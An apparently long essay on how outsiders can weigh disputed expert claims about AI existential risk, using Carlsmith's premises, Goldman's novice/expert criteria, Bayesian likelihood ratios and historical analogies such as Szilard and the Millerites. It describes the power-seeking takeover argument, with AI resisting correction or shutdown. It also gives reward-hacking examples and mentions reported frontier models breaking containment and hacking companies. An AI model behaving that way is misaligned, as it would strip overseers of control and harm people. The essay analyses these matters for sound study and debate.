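# Judging expert claims about AI outcomes when only insiders find them persuasive

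## The problem: expert claims that outsiders cannot check

Many people who work on artificial intelligence believe that it may cause an existential catastrophe: human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. Others of equal standing in the field think the danger is remote. Both groups are talking about systems that nobody has built yet, so an outsider, meaning someone who must form a view without working close to the subject, cannot run an experiment to decide between them. Outsiders face the same difficulty with the more hopeful claim that AI will soon transform the economy. Both are cases of what philosophers call the novice/expert problem, which is how a layperson can decide which of several disagreeing experts to believe.

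People in the field often summarise their view as P(doom), the probability they give to AI causing an existential catastrophe. The numbers run from near zero to near certainty. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99 percent, while Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, calls doom far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of these people mean extinction, and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern machine learning, puts the figure at 10 to 20 percent and adds that anyone who gives such an estimate is guessing. The journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a figure like 10 percent sounds scientific but has no data behind it. She is right about the lack of data, but an informed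 guess can still carry some information, and an outsider who ignores the numbers must still decide how worried to be.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes being in this position. He writes that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried he should be. He had thought far more about climate change than about AI, and he knew that very intelligent people disagreed with him about which was more worrying.

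### The argument for catastrophe and the main replies

The main argument is that companies are trying to build AI systems that make plans, pursue goals and outperform people at the kinds of work that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, but nobody has a reliable way to give such a system exactly the goals its makers intend. Power is useful for almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goals would have a reason to acquire resources and to prevent people from correcting it or switching it off. A capable enough system would succeed, and people would not get control back.

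Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks this into six premises about what will happen by 2070: (1) it will be possible and affordable to build systems of this kind; (2) developers will have strong reasons to build and use them; (3) it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look attractive to use; (4) some systems in use will seek power and cause on the order of a trillion dollars of damage; (5) this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe. Each premise's probability is conditional on the earlier premises, so multiplying the six gives the probability that all of them are true. Carlsmith's estimate was about 5 percent in April 2021 and above 10 percent by May 2022, and he called it highly unstable.

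Multiplying the probabilities of the premises accounts for some of the spread in P(doom), because people who differ moderately on every premise can reach results hundreds of times apart. As a hypothetical example, someone who gives every premise 90 percent ends at 53 percent. Giving each premise 60 percent leads to about 5 percent, and giving each 30 percent leads to less than 0.1 percent.

Critics attack several premises. Some doubt that anyone will be able to build such powerful systems by 2070, and a few philosophers deny that a future without humans would be a catastrophe. The most relevant objection here is to the step from "power is useful" to "AI will take it". The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money is useful for many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares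 about other people, fairness and the law. He argues that anyone predicting catastrophe must show that AI systems will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is a much stronger claim than that power would help them.

Defenders of the argument answer with cases in which training went wrong. One agent, rewarded for minimising the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, then collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts these cases but notes that they involve very simple systems, and he expects such errors to shrink as systems learn from broader experience. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he concedes is far from the best, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

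That exchange is weak evidence because GPT-4o is an old model, and what a system says in conversation may differ from what it does when it acts on its own for hours. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) mentions reports of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, that violated their instructions during testing and in some cases broke out of containment and hacked into real companies. Such incidents make it harder to attribute misbehaviour to toy systems. But they fall far short of the permanent disempowerment of humanity, so they don't meet Thorstad's demand for an argument about degree.

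Thorstad's objection should lower an outsider's estimate less than it might seem, because accepting it removes a reason for alarm without adding a reason for confidence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim about power but doubts that it predicts much. It says that Thorstad's earlier work shows a lack of support for the claim but doesn't offer a comprehensive case against it.

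### Claims that time will settle, and claims that it may not

These disputes are mostly about facts. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of optimists and pessimists on a well-known podcast, found that they differ mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about what causes what, and much less in their moral values. Events could in principle show who was right, but whether they will do so in time depends on the kind of claim.

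Predictions about AI capabilities can be checked within years. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), some experts claim that AI will entirely displace human labour by 2027. People without a computer science degree will be able to check that. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only specialists can judge its truth and exoteric if anyone can, and he notes that a statement can pass from esoteric to exoteric. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens.

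Bayesian reasoning gives a measure of how much such a check is worth. One starts with prior odds, the odds one gives a claim before an observation, and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A few resolved predictions can greatly change an outsider's confidence in an expert. Suppose an outsider gives odds of 1 to 4 (20 percent) that an expert has a real method for predicting AI progress. Suppose also that a real method would get a given prediction right 80 percent of the time, and guesswork 40 percent of the time. One success then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the odds to 1 to 2 (33 percent). Five independent successes multiply the original odds by 32, raising them to 8 to 1 (89 percent).

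Arguments for catastrophe allow nothing of the sort. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) recounts. Take the figure as exactly 10 percent and set it against the view that the risk is negligible. Ten uneventful years are 90 percent likely on Hubinger's view and almost certain on the other, a likelihood ratio of 0.9. An outsider who began at even odds between the two would end the decade at 47 percent for Hubinger. If the catastrophe did happen, the confirmation would be of no use to anyone. (A dated claim of near certainty is another matter: survival would all but refute it.)

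Still, outsiders can check some of Carlsmith's premises as events unfold, even if they cannot check the last ones. The premises about capability and incentives will resolve before any catastrophe, and the one about a trillion dollars of damage might too.

### Inside view, outside view and deference

Because there are no resolved cases, both the alarmed and the dismissive rely on the inside view: they forecast from the mechanism of the case at hand. Carlsmith's premises are an example. The outside view instead asks how similar cases turned out, but someone has to choose which cases count as similar. Every earlier prophecy of human extinction has failed, which is reassuring, but if one had come true, nobody would have survived to record it. A more worrying comparison is with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith finds this comparison suggestive but far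 from conclusive, because chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice yet never controlled their fate, and because chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will shape much of how AI systems come about. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that polled 272 experts, cites the lack of base rates as one reason estimates of risks such as misalignment (AI systems with goals their makers did not intend) are especially hard to calibrate.

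Many outsiders therefore rely on deference, which means moving one's belief toward someone else's because of who they are, not because of the reasons they give. Experts may do this too. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of quotations on a campaigning book's website, quotes Hinton saying in 2024 that his personal estimate was more than 50 percent, well above the 10 to 20 percent that Axios reports. A natural reading is that Hinton gives the lower figure to allow for the views of colleagues who worry less.

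Philosophers disagree about whether to defer to experts on questions like this. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts judging under uncertainty are not significantly more often right than novices, and that much the same biases affect both. If that holds for AI, it undercuts deference to LeCun as much as to Hinton. Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, worries about laypeople deciding between rival experts, because experts are usually unreliable when they judge questions outside their own field, and laypeople would be doing the same with less training. Levy's caution is harder to apply to AI than to climate science, because machine learning, computer security, economics and philosophy all have some claim to the question.

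### Who the insiders are

An insider, in the loosest sense, is anyone whose work or community is close to the claim, which includes people who have little in common. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes how political leaders defer to an "AI expert community" that mixes computer scientists, technology executives and think-tank researchers. It also describes how people responding to a 2023 public statement on extinction risk treated a divided field as if it had one opinion.

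The differences between groups of experts are large. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable. But a reader who is told only that "an AI expert" is or isn't worried should still want to know which group the expert belongs to.

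LeCun is an insider who led AI research at a large technology company and has since founded his own company, AMI Labs. According to TVW, he regards centralised control of AI as the biggest danger, because AI will mediate what people read and hear. Executives who promise rapid and benign transformation are also insiders. Their confidence is no easier for an outsider to verify than Hubinger's alarm, and it needs the same checks.

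### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman asked what a novice could use, without becoming an expert, to choose between two experts who contradict each other. He listed five sources: the arguments the experts present, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who rate experts (including formal credentials), evidence of interests and biases, and track records. Levy, his main critic, agrees that people use all of these, but argues that using any of them well in a lasting dispute takes expertise.

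**Arguments.** A novice can sometimes follow an argument and accept it on its merits. More often, Goldman thinks, the novice judges the performance, since an expert who answers every objection probably knows more than a rival who cannot. Levy replies that this test rewards practised debaters, whether or not they are right. Goldman also distinguishes statements a novice cannot understand from those a novice understands but cannot assess, and the argument for AI catastrophe consists largely of the second kind. Anyone can grasp that power is useful for most goals, but even specialists cannot look up whether a future system will pursue it ruthlessly. An outsider can therefore check the logic, and can notice a missing step like the one in Thorstad's bank example, but will struggle to put a probability on the premises.

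Consensus among experts would help outsiders a great deal, but the NeurIPS paper reports "immense disagreement" among scientific experts about the present state of AI, let alone its future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. These researchers agree about policy but may not agree about the risk, since a person who puts it at 2 percent might favour a slowdown as readily as one who puts it at 50 percent. Agreement among many experts is also weaker evidence when they have taken their opinions from one another.

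**Appraisals and credentials.** Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Hinton and Bengio are alarmed and LeCun is not, so the prize does not help an outsider choose between their views. On Goldman's account, credentials are evidence that someone has mastered the methods and basic facts of a discipline, but no discipline has settled methods for forecasting what AI systems more capable than people would do. In Field's survey, 63 percent of the experts had either never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that power and self-preservation serve most goals, or had only heard the term. They may be right to be unmoved by the idea, but their qualifications in machine learning do not show that they have examined it.

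**Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with drug-company sponsors. Outsiders can often find out who pays an expert, but with AI it is hard to tell which claims would serve the expert's financial interests. Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's warning for fear marketing, weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Others took it for a communications blunder, which would hurt the company rather than help it. LeCun also has a company to promote. Goldman's rule is to favour the unbiased expert when only one of the rivals has a clear bias, which is seldom the case here.

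**Track record.** Goldman thinks this may be the novice's best source of evidence, because using it doesn't require understanding how the expert reaches an answer. Levy objects that in lasting disputes the experts also disagree about what counts as a success, and that disputes tend not to last where records are clear. Goldman seems to be right about capability predictions, since many of them come with dates and the public can try the systems. For predictions of catastrophe, the outsider has to rely on an expert's record on a different question. An expert who has repeatedly foreseen what AI systems would be able to do has earned trust on Carlsmith's opening premise, but much less on the later ones, about what goals those systems will have and whether anyone will be able to stop them.

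## When failure to convince outsiders counts against an argument

Goldman's five sources of evidence all concern the experts. An outsider can also consider whether an argument has convinced other outsiders. If most of the economists, lawyers and physicists who have heard the case for AI catastrophe remain unconvinced, the case may be bad, or it may be good but hard to follow.

A likelihood ratio measures how much an argument's failure to convince outsiders counts against it. An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Suppose someone thinks an argument has a 50 percent chance of being sound, then learns that it did not convince the outsiders who heard it. If unsound arguments of this kind fail to convince outsiders 90 percent of the time and sound ones fail 70 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The probability that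 the argument is sound then falls only slightly, to about 44 percent.

Now suppose the argument is so simple that a sound version would leave only 20 percent of outsiders unconvinced. The ratio is 0.2/0.9, and the probability that the argument is sound falls to about 18 percent. The observation is the same in both cases, so the results differ only because of how easily a sound argument of each kind should convince people.

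| Chance that outsiders stay unconvinced if the argument is sound | Chance if it is unsound | Probability of soundness if they stay unconvinced | Probability of soundness if they come round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 18% | 89% |
| 70% | 90% | 44% | 75% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

An advocate may explain away a failure to convince outsiders by saying that they would reject the argument whether or not it was sound. The table's bottom row covers this case, and its last column shows that convincing outsiders would then be no evidence for the argument either. An advocate who dismisses the doubts of economists but counts a senator's conversion as support is inconsistent, because the two judgements rely on different rows. So is a sceptic who cites the economists' doubts but attributes the senator's conversion to hype.

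The doubts of people who have never heard the argument are not evidence against it, because they would be unconvinced whether or not it was sound. Among outsiders who have heard it, the weight of their doubts depends on whether they judged independently. If ten did, each with the 0.78 ratio, their refusals would lower even odds to a probability of about 7 percent. But if all ten lack the same piece of background knowledge, the tenth refusal adds almost nothing to the first. An outsider who identifies a false premise is more useful than another who says the argument sounds like science fiction, because others can check the premise.

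Researchers have measured how much the arguments persuade the public. Those measurements show how often people accept this particular argument, but the table's first column requires how often they would accept it if it were sound. Philosophers have given very different answers to that question.

### Ideal audiences and real ones

Peter van Inwagen (2005) argues in *The Problem of Evil* that an argument can succeed without convincing its opponents. He imagines an atheist and a theist debating whether the amount of suffering in the world shows that God cannot exist. Their audience is a group of agnostics who are highly intelligent, rational, well informed and attentive, and who want only to reach a correct belief. The debaters do not try to change each other's minds, and consider only whether the agnostics will accept each premise. In van Inwagen's view, an argument succeeds if it would convince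 such an audience of its conclusion despite the opponent's best objections.

Judging an argument by whether it would persuade ideal agnostics is a useful correction to how people often argue about AI. Neither LeCun nor Hinton is a neutral judge of the case for catastrophe, so the failure of either to persuade the other doesn't count against his argument. But nobody can poll ideal agnostics, so a crank whose theory every real audience has rejected can always say that a better audience would have accepted it.

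Philosophers also disagree about how strict the test should be. Van Inwagen thinks that every argument for a substantive philosophical thesis fails his test. Fischer and Tognazzini (2007), in *Exploring Evil and Philosophical Failure*, find this puzzling, since he rejects stricter tests because no argument could pass them. They suggest a weaker test, under which an argument has some success if it makes a neutral agnostic more inclined to accept the conclusion. David Alexander objects that, on van Inwagen's account, anyone who starts out agnostic about a philosophical thesis should remain agnostic forever.

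Hanna (2014), in *Philosophical success*, notes that van Inwagen sometimes seems to want proof beyond reasonable doubt and sometimes only a conclusion that is more likely true than not. Hanna prefers a standard closer to the weaker one. He argues that very strict standards tend to be self-defeating, because an argument for adopting one would probably fail to meet it. He also denies that ideal listeners would all agree, since they could be equally clever and fair and still have different intuitions about a premise. A good argument might therefore persuade only some of them.

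Whether an argument about AI counts as failing to convince outsiders can depend on how far it has to move them. Someone who says AI will almost certainly kill everyone has to bring agnostics close to certainty, while someone who says the chance is 10 percent, and that this is far too high, only has to bring them to 10 percent.

Van Inwagen's own reply to the argument from evil shows how much this matters. He offers what he calls a defence, a story that he doesn't claim to be true but that might well be true for all the audience knows. His illustration is a single mother, Clarissa, who left two small children alone late at night. An aunt concludes that she is unfit to raise them. A friend answers that perhaps one of the children fell ill and Clarissa, who has no phone or car, went to find help. The friend doesn't know that this happened, but it is a real possibility, and it is enough to show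 that the aunt has proved nothing. (An unknown identical twin would be too remote a possibility to help.)

Thorstad's objection to the case for catastrophe can work in the same way. An AI system might find power useful and still not seize it, because it also cared about people and the law. That is a real possibility, and it should stop an agnostic from concluding that catastrophe is nearly certain. It is a much weaker objection to an estimate of 10 percent, which already leaves a 90 percent chance that something like this is true.

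Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca, who revived the study of rhetoric in the 1950s, help explain why appeals to an ideal audience go wrong so easily. As *Perelman's Universal Audience* (2002) recounts, they call an argument persuasive if it is meant to be valid only for a particular audience, and convincing if it is meant to win over every rational being. The speaker constructs this second, "universal" audience. *The New Rhetoric* (University of Notre Dame Press) says it can take several forms, including God, an elite, and all reasonable and competent people, and that it is never fixed or absolute. The podcast Mere Rhetoric (2016) quotes their warning that one speaker's universal audience can look to outsiders like just another particular one.

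A writer on AI safety might try to address any reasonable person but end up writing for colleagues, who are used to treating minds as computation and don't mind strange conclusions. If economists read the argument and aren't convinced, they may have exposed an assumption that the writer didn't know was there. The writer can then state the assumption and defend it. It would be dishonest to dismiss the economists instead by saying that nobody who has really thought about the matter disagrees. Dismissive experts do the same when they decide that a scientist who talks about extinction is no longer a serious scientist. In both cases the remaining agreement is worthless as evidence, because people were excluded for disagreeing.

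Real audiences can also split in ways that an ideal audience would not. Hanna cites a survey in which 72.8 percent of philosophy faculty accepted or leaned towards atheism, while 72.3 percent of those who specialised in philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism. The specialists probably know the arguments better than anyone, but Hanna says that people who already believe in God may be more likely to choose the specialty. Similarly, if safety researchers are more worried than the rest of the field, that could be because they know the arguments better or because people who are already worried are more likely to become safety researchers, and an outsider can't tell which from the size of the gap.

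### Arguments that take many steps

In *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI catastrophe, argues that sound arguments can fail because people tend to underestimate "inferential distance", the gap between what a listener already accepts and the speaker's conclusion. He thinks we underestimate it because our ancestors lived in small bands where everyone knew much the same things, so an explanation rarely had to go back more than a step. A modern specialist may have to go back a dozen steps, and one who starts too close to the conclusion will sound foolish even if the argument is good.

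Length alone could turn an argument's failure to convince outsiders from strong evidence against it into weak evidence. Suppose that each step of a sound argument gets across to a listener 90 percent of the time. A two-step argument would then fail to convince 19 percent of listeners, and a twelve-step argument would fail to convince 72 percent. These figures are close to those in the top two rows of the table.

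However, a long argument also has more places to go wrong, because the probabilities of its steps multiply, as they do for Carlsmith's premises. If each step is 97 percent likely to be right, a two-step argument has a 94 percent chance of being right throughout, and a twelve-step argument has a 69 percent chance. An advocate who says that outsiders are a dozen steps away from the conclusion should therefore expect them to begin with less confidence in the argument. Many forecasters distrust long chains of reasoning for this reason.

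The case for AI catastrophe is hard to judge by whether it convinces outsiders, because it has a short form and a long form. The short form is that it may be unsafe to build something much more capable than people. Most listeners understand this at once, and many agree. The long form has to answer objections that such systems are centuries away, that software cannot affect the physical world, or that engineers will fix the problems as they arise. Some of the answers are much stranger than the original argument. The short form can show that there is some danger, but the long form is needed to convince anyone that the probability is high.

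If AI catastrophe were obvious, as some campaigners say, informed outsiders ought to agree in large numbers. Their failure to do so is good evidence that catastrophe isn't obvious, but much weaker evidence that it won't happen.

If inferential distance explains why outsiders are unconvinced, those who work through the intermediate steps should come round more often than those who hear a summary. If they study the subject for months and still disagree, distance is no longer a good explanation. It also can't explain the dissent of critics who already knew the background. LeCun understands machine learning as well as almost anyone, and Thorstad has written at length on the case for catastrophe. Their dissent should count for more than that of many people who have read only a headline.

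Inventors of perpetual-motion machines also complain that their critics haven't read far enough. An outsider can ask the inventor or an AI researcher which well-informed people disagree, and which step of the argument they reject. Carlsmith's six premises make this question easy to answer, since a critic can give each one a probability. If the argument's defender always replies that critics haven't understood it, and never that they reject a particular premise, the outsider has reason to suspect that the complaint is just an excuse.

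### Subjects that only experts can judge

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, C. Thi Nguyen describes subjects in which even a patient explanation may not help outsiders. He calls a subject "subtle" if non-experts have no way to test who is an expert in it. Axe-throwing is not subtle, because anybody can check whether a person can hit a target. Aeronautical engineering is not subtle either. Few people can follow an engineer's calculations, but everyone can see that planes rarely crash, so passengers have reason to trust the profession's licences.

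When a subject has no test that outsiders can use, they can sometimes judge it by another subject that relies on it. Hardly anyone can judge a result in particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and everyone can tell whether a reactor works. The philosopher Philip Kitcher calls this indirect calibration. A cognitive island is a subject that is both subtle (it has no such test of its own) and isolated (it has no link to a subject that has one). Nguyen thinks the most likely examples are morality and aesthetics. He also allows for "cognitive swamps", which have tests and links that outsiders find very hard to use. His example is high-end finance before the mortgage crash, when insiders were offering reassurance that outsiders had no good way to check.

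Outsiders can check some claims about AI. Anyone can try a chatbot and see whether it writes working code. Companies also train commercial systems with methods that came partly from safety research, which gives outsiders indirect grounds for trusting those methods. But no product depends on correctly forecasting what an AI system far more capable than people would choose to do, so such a forecast could be badly wrong for decades without anything breaking. Outsiders therefore have weak grounds, at best, for judging these forecasts.

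Their doubts are then weak evidence, because they would probably respond in much the same way to a sound argument and an unsound one. This helps an insider with an unpopular view, but the rest of Nguyen's paper raises a problem for insiders too. The people on an island must use the judgement they already have to decide whom to trust. Someone with good judgement will pick good advisers and improve, but someone with bad judgement will pick advisers who share the fault and become more confident. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and he stresses that it can form without laziness, malice or closed-mindedness. An insider who says that outsiders cannot judge the argument therefore cannot treat agreement among insiders as proof of it, since an astrologer could say with equal justification that only astrologers can judge astrology.

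Trusting everybody equally would not help either. Nguyen cites computer models by Bert Baumgaertner in which people stop filtering their sources. Their beliefs become more accurate only if the most confident people also tend to be right; otherwise, the most entrenched beliefs prevail.

Still, Nguyen thinks expert advice can be useful on an island. A complete novice may be unable to tell whom to trust, but most people who need advice already know something that can help them decide. For example, a student might trust an adviser who keeps raising objections that the student hadn't thought of and, on reflection, finds better than the original view. Someone might also trust a friend's judgement on a sensitive matter because it has been good on related matters that they understand.

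Outsiders can check what AI experts write about fields the outsiders know. An economist could read what safety researchers write about growth and labour markets, and a lawyer could read what they write about liability. If the writing is careless where the reader can check it, that is a reason to doubt the parts the reader cannot check. The same test applies to critics who dismiss the danger. It is better than counting credentials, but it won't settle the dispute, because someone who is good at economics may still be bad at predicting the goals of future machines.

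It also won't produce a list of experts that everyone accepts. Nguyen thinks that a "public license", an uncontroversial way to say who the experts are, is impossible on an island where people deeply disagree. Libertarians and progressives may agree on who counts as an economist and still rank the economists differently. A government that wants advice on AI catastrophe has the same problem. A panel of mostly safety researchers will probably give a different answer from a panel of mostly industry engineers, and each side will say that the government chose the wrong people.

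### Refusing to follow a convincing argument

The views so far deal with outsiders who find an argument unconvincing, but some outsiders find it convincing and still refuse to believe it. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, defends them in Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes, and thought he was obviously right. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously right, until the replies to them persuaded him again. He stopped going back and forth when he read other cranks, who also seemed to have overwhelming evidence but whose theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood, for example, could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors.

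Alexander calls this policy epistemic learned helplessness and gives a Bayesian reason for it. If a false argument in some field would sound just as convincing to him as a true one, his being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1, and he should keep his prior. He confines the policy to notoriously deceptive kinds of argument in fields he knows little about. He thinks it is sensible for most people to apply it more widely, because otherwise any smooth talker could convince them of anything. A law student commenting on the essay gives *Buck v. Bell* as an example, the 1927 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation. Nearly everyone involved had convincing arguments for it, and the only dissenting judge, Pierce Butler, gave no reasons.

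Readers of AI forecasts can also use Alexander's solution to test their own judgment. They can read the best arguments that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, that it will bring abundance, and that the technology is about to stall. If they find each argument compelling in turn, they have learned that feeling compelled is a poor guide on this subject, since the three can't all be right.

The policy is easy to abuse because it protects false beliefs as well as true ones. Alexander points out that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" is the claim that sounds weird. He also admits that only people who take strange arguments seriously can discover that something basic is wrong. If everyone followed the policy, society would never correct such mistakes.

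Applying it to AI also raises two problems. First, Alexander could rely on the professors of archaeology because they agreed with one another about Velikovsky, but an outsider to AI has no such agreement to rely on. Second, Alexander concludes more than his own arithmetic supports. He says he will refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the argument is right, but a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves a prior unchanged. Someone who thought there was a 5 percent chance of catastrophe before hearing the argument should still think so afterwards, and 5 percent may be more than enough to justify action.

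If outsiders all follow Alexander's advice, they will remain unconvinced whether or not the argument is sound. Their doubts then belong in the bottom row of the table and carry no information about the argument, so another outsider can't cite them as evidence against it, even though learned helplessness can give a person a good reason not to change their mind.

### The difference between an unconvincing argument and a false claim

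People often move from "the evidence does not convince me" to "it isn't going to happen" without noticing that the second statement needs support of its own. A bad argument can have a true conclusion. The probability of a claim, when there is one main argument for it, is

P(claim) = P(sound) + P(unsound) × P(claim if the argument is unsound)

Suppose an outsider thinks the claim would have a 5 percent chance of being true even if the argument for it were worthless. If the argument has a 50 percent chance of being sound, the claim has a 52.5 percent chance of being true. If outsiders then reject the argument when it should have been easy to accept, the probability that it is sound falls to 18 percent, and the probability of the claim falls to about 22 percent. If somebody refutes the argument completely, the probability of the claim falls to 5 percent. Lowering it further would take evidence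 against the claim itself, such as a demonstration that AI systems become easier to control as they become more capable.

That last 5 percent is the person's prior, and a lot of the disagreement about AI is about priors. If the argument fails, someone who thinks human extinction within a century is a one-in-a-million event will go back to that number, while someone who thinks creating a more intelligent species is dangerous on its face will go back to a much higher one. When both say the evidence is unconvincing, they may agree entirely about the evidence. It would be clearer to say "my prior is low", because others could then ask where the prior came from.

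A lack of evidence counts against a claim that predicts there should be some. For example, everyday experience refutes the claim that any AI system as capable as today's chatbots would openly turn on its users. The usual argument is about systems that are better than people at strategy and at hiding their intentions, so good behaviour by current systems is weaker evidence against it. But advocates have to say roughly how capable a system must be before we should expect to see the danger. If the answer is always "more capable than the ones we have", no observation could count against the claim, and outsiders may reasonably keep their prior.

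Failure to convince also counts for more when the person has looked harder at the argument. A newspaper article may fail to convince because it left out the strongest part of the case. A book by the leading advocates should include it, so a careful reader who finishes the book unconvinced has learned more about the argument than someone who skimmed the article. Even then, the reader has learned mostly about the quality of the argument, and less about whether its conclusion is true.

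### Failed prophecies and Leo Szilard

If outsiders cannot judge the argument directly, they can try the outside view. For example, *The AI Messiah*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares belief in transformative AI with older beliefs in a coming superhuman power. People have expected the end of the world many times, usually within their own lifetimes and usually believing they were among the few who understood. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. Miller had worked out his dates from the Book of Daniel, and thousands of people found his calculation convincing.

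Like millenarian movements, the AI risk community is small and believes that it lives at the decisive moment in history, and that ordinary concerns matter little by comparison. One reply is that people who work on AI risk reason more carefully than millenarians did: they state probabilities, invite criticism and sometimes change their minds. That may be true, but a movement's good opinion of its own reasoning is no evidence that it reasons well, since the Millerites thought well of their reasoning too. An outsider would want to see evidence of careful reasoning in the community's record of resolved predictions.

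Another reply is that AI is different because the case for catastrophe describes a mechanism, parts of which already exist, whereas a prophecy rests on revelation. This reply is better, but relying on it is risky, because anyone could reject any comparison with the past by saying that a superintelligent system would be unlike anything before it. Historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even with full archives and hindsight, so a confident account of how an unprecedented machine will behave deserves some suspicion. Still, the fact that electricity and television didn't replace most mental work doesn't show that AI can't, since there was never a plausible way for television to do it.

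People who want a more flattering comparison cite Leo Szilard. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each split atom releases neutrons that split further atoms. He filed patents on the idea and in 1936 assigned one to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Few physicists took much interest. At the end of 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found evidence that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them. Szilard urged physicists to stop publishing their results, in case Germany used them to build a bomb. He later recalled that Enrico Fermi thought a chain reaction only a remote possibility, perhaps 10 percent, and that Isidor Rabi answered that 10 percent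 is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

Szilard was right about the chain reaction, and his story shows that distinguished people can dismiss a warning that turns out to be true. But it is a strange example of outsiders failing to understand an insider, because the doubters included Rutherford and Fermi, who knew more nuclear physics than Szilard did. In 1934 nobody knew of an element that would sustain a chain reaction, and Szilard's own guesses were wrong, so a physicist who said then that the evidence was unconvincing was correct. Rutherford's mistake was to go further and call the idea moonshine. And the danger Szilard feared most, a German bomb, never came close to happening.

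It is hard to judge a warning that convinces only insiders by how often similar warnings came true, because people can disagree about which warnings are similar. Suppose, hypothetically, that one person counts 200 prophecies of the end of the world and finds that none came true. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, gives the next such warning a 1 in 202 chance of coming true, or 0.5 percent. Another person counts ten warnings by scientists about a new technology and finds that four came true. The same rule gives 5 in 12, or about 42 percent. The two people could agree about every case in history and still differ by a factor of more than 80, because they disagree about whether AI researchers are more like preachers or physicists, which is the question the count was supposed to answer.

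Even with an agreed definition, the records would be poor. People remember Szilard because the bomb worked and Miller because the world did not end as he predicted. They have forgotten thousands of engineers' memos that predicted disasters, rightly or wrongly, and that managers filed away. Warnings that people acted on are even harder to judge. Before 2000, programmers repaired a lot of software that might have failed when the date changed. Little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or none was coming. Whether a warning counts as having failed to convince also depends on the year one picks. Szilard's idea was eccentric in 1934 but a government project by 1942.

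These cases are still instructive, though they shouldn't be treated as a base rate. Szilard's case shows that experts can disbelieve a true warning, but they have also disbelieved so many false ones that their disbelief is no argument in a warning's favor. The clearest difference between Szilard and Miller is that Szilard could say what would change other physicists' minds. A chain reaction might be possible if uranium gave off spare neutrons when it split; otherwise, his fears about uranium were groundless. In March 1939 he and Walter Zinn ran the experiment at Columbia University and saw the neutrons. Miller's followers had nothing to check until the predicted day arrived. An outsider can ask AI researchers, both the dismissive and the alarmed, what result could arrive within a few years and would make them change their estimate.

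## Shared intuitions, selection and motive: what agreement among insiders is worth

In 1934 Leo Szilard had almost nobody on his side, but people who warn about AI today have plenty of company. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a public letter about the risk of losing control of the technology. Even this many people who know the technology well could all be wrong if they all took the idea from the same source.

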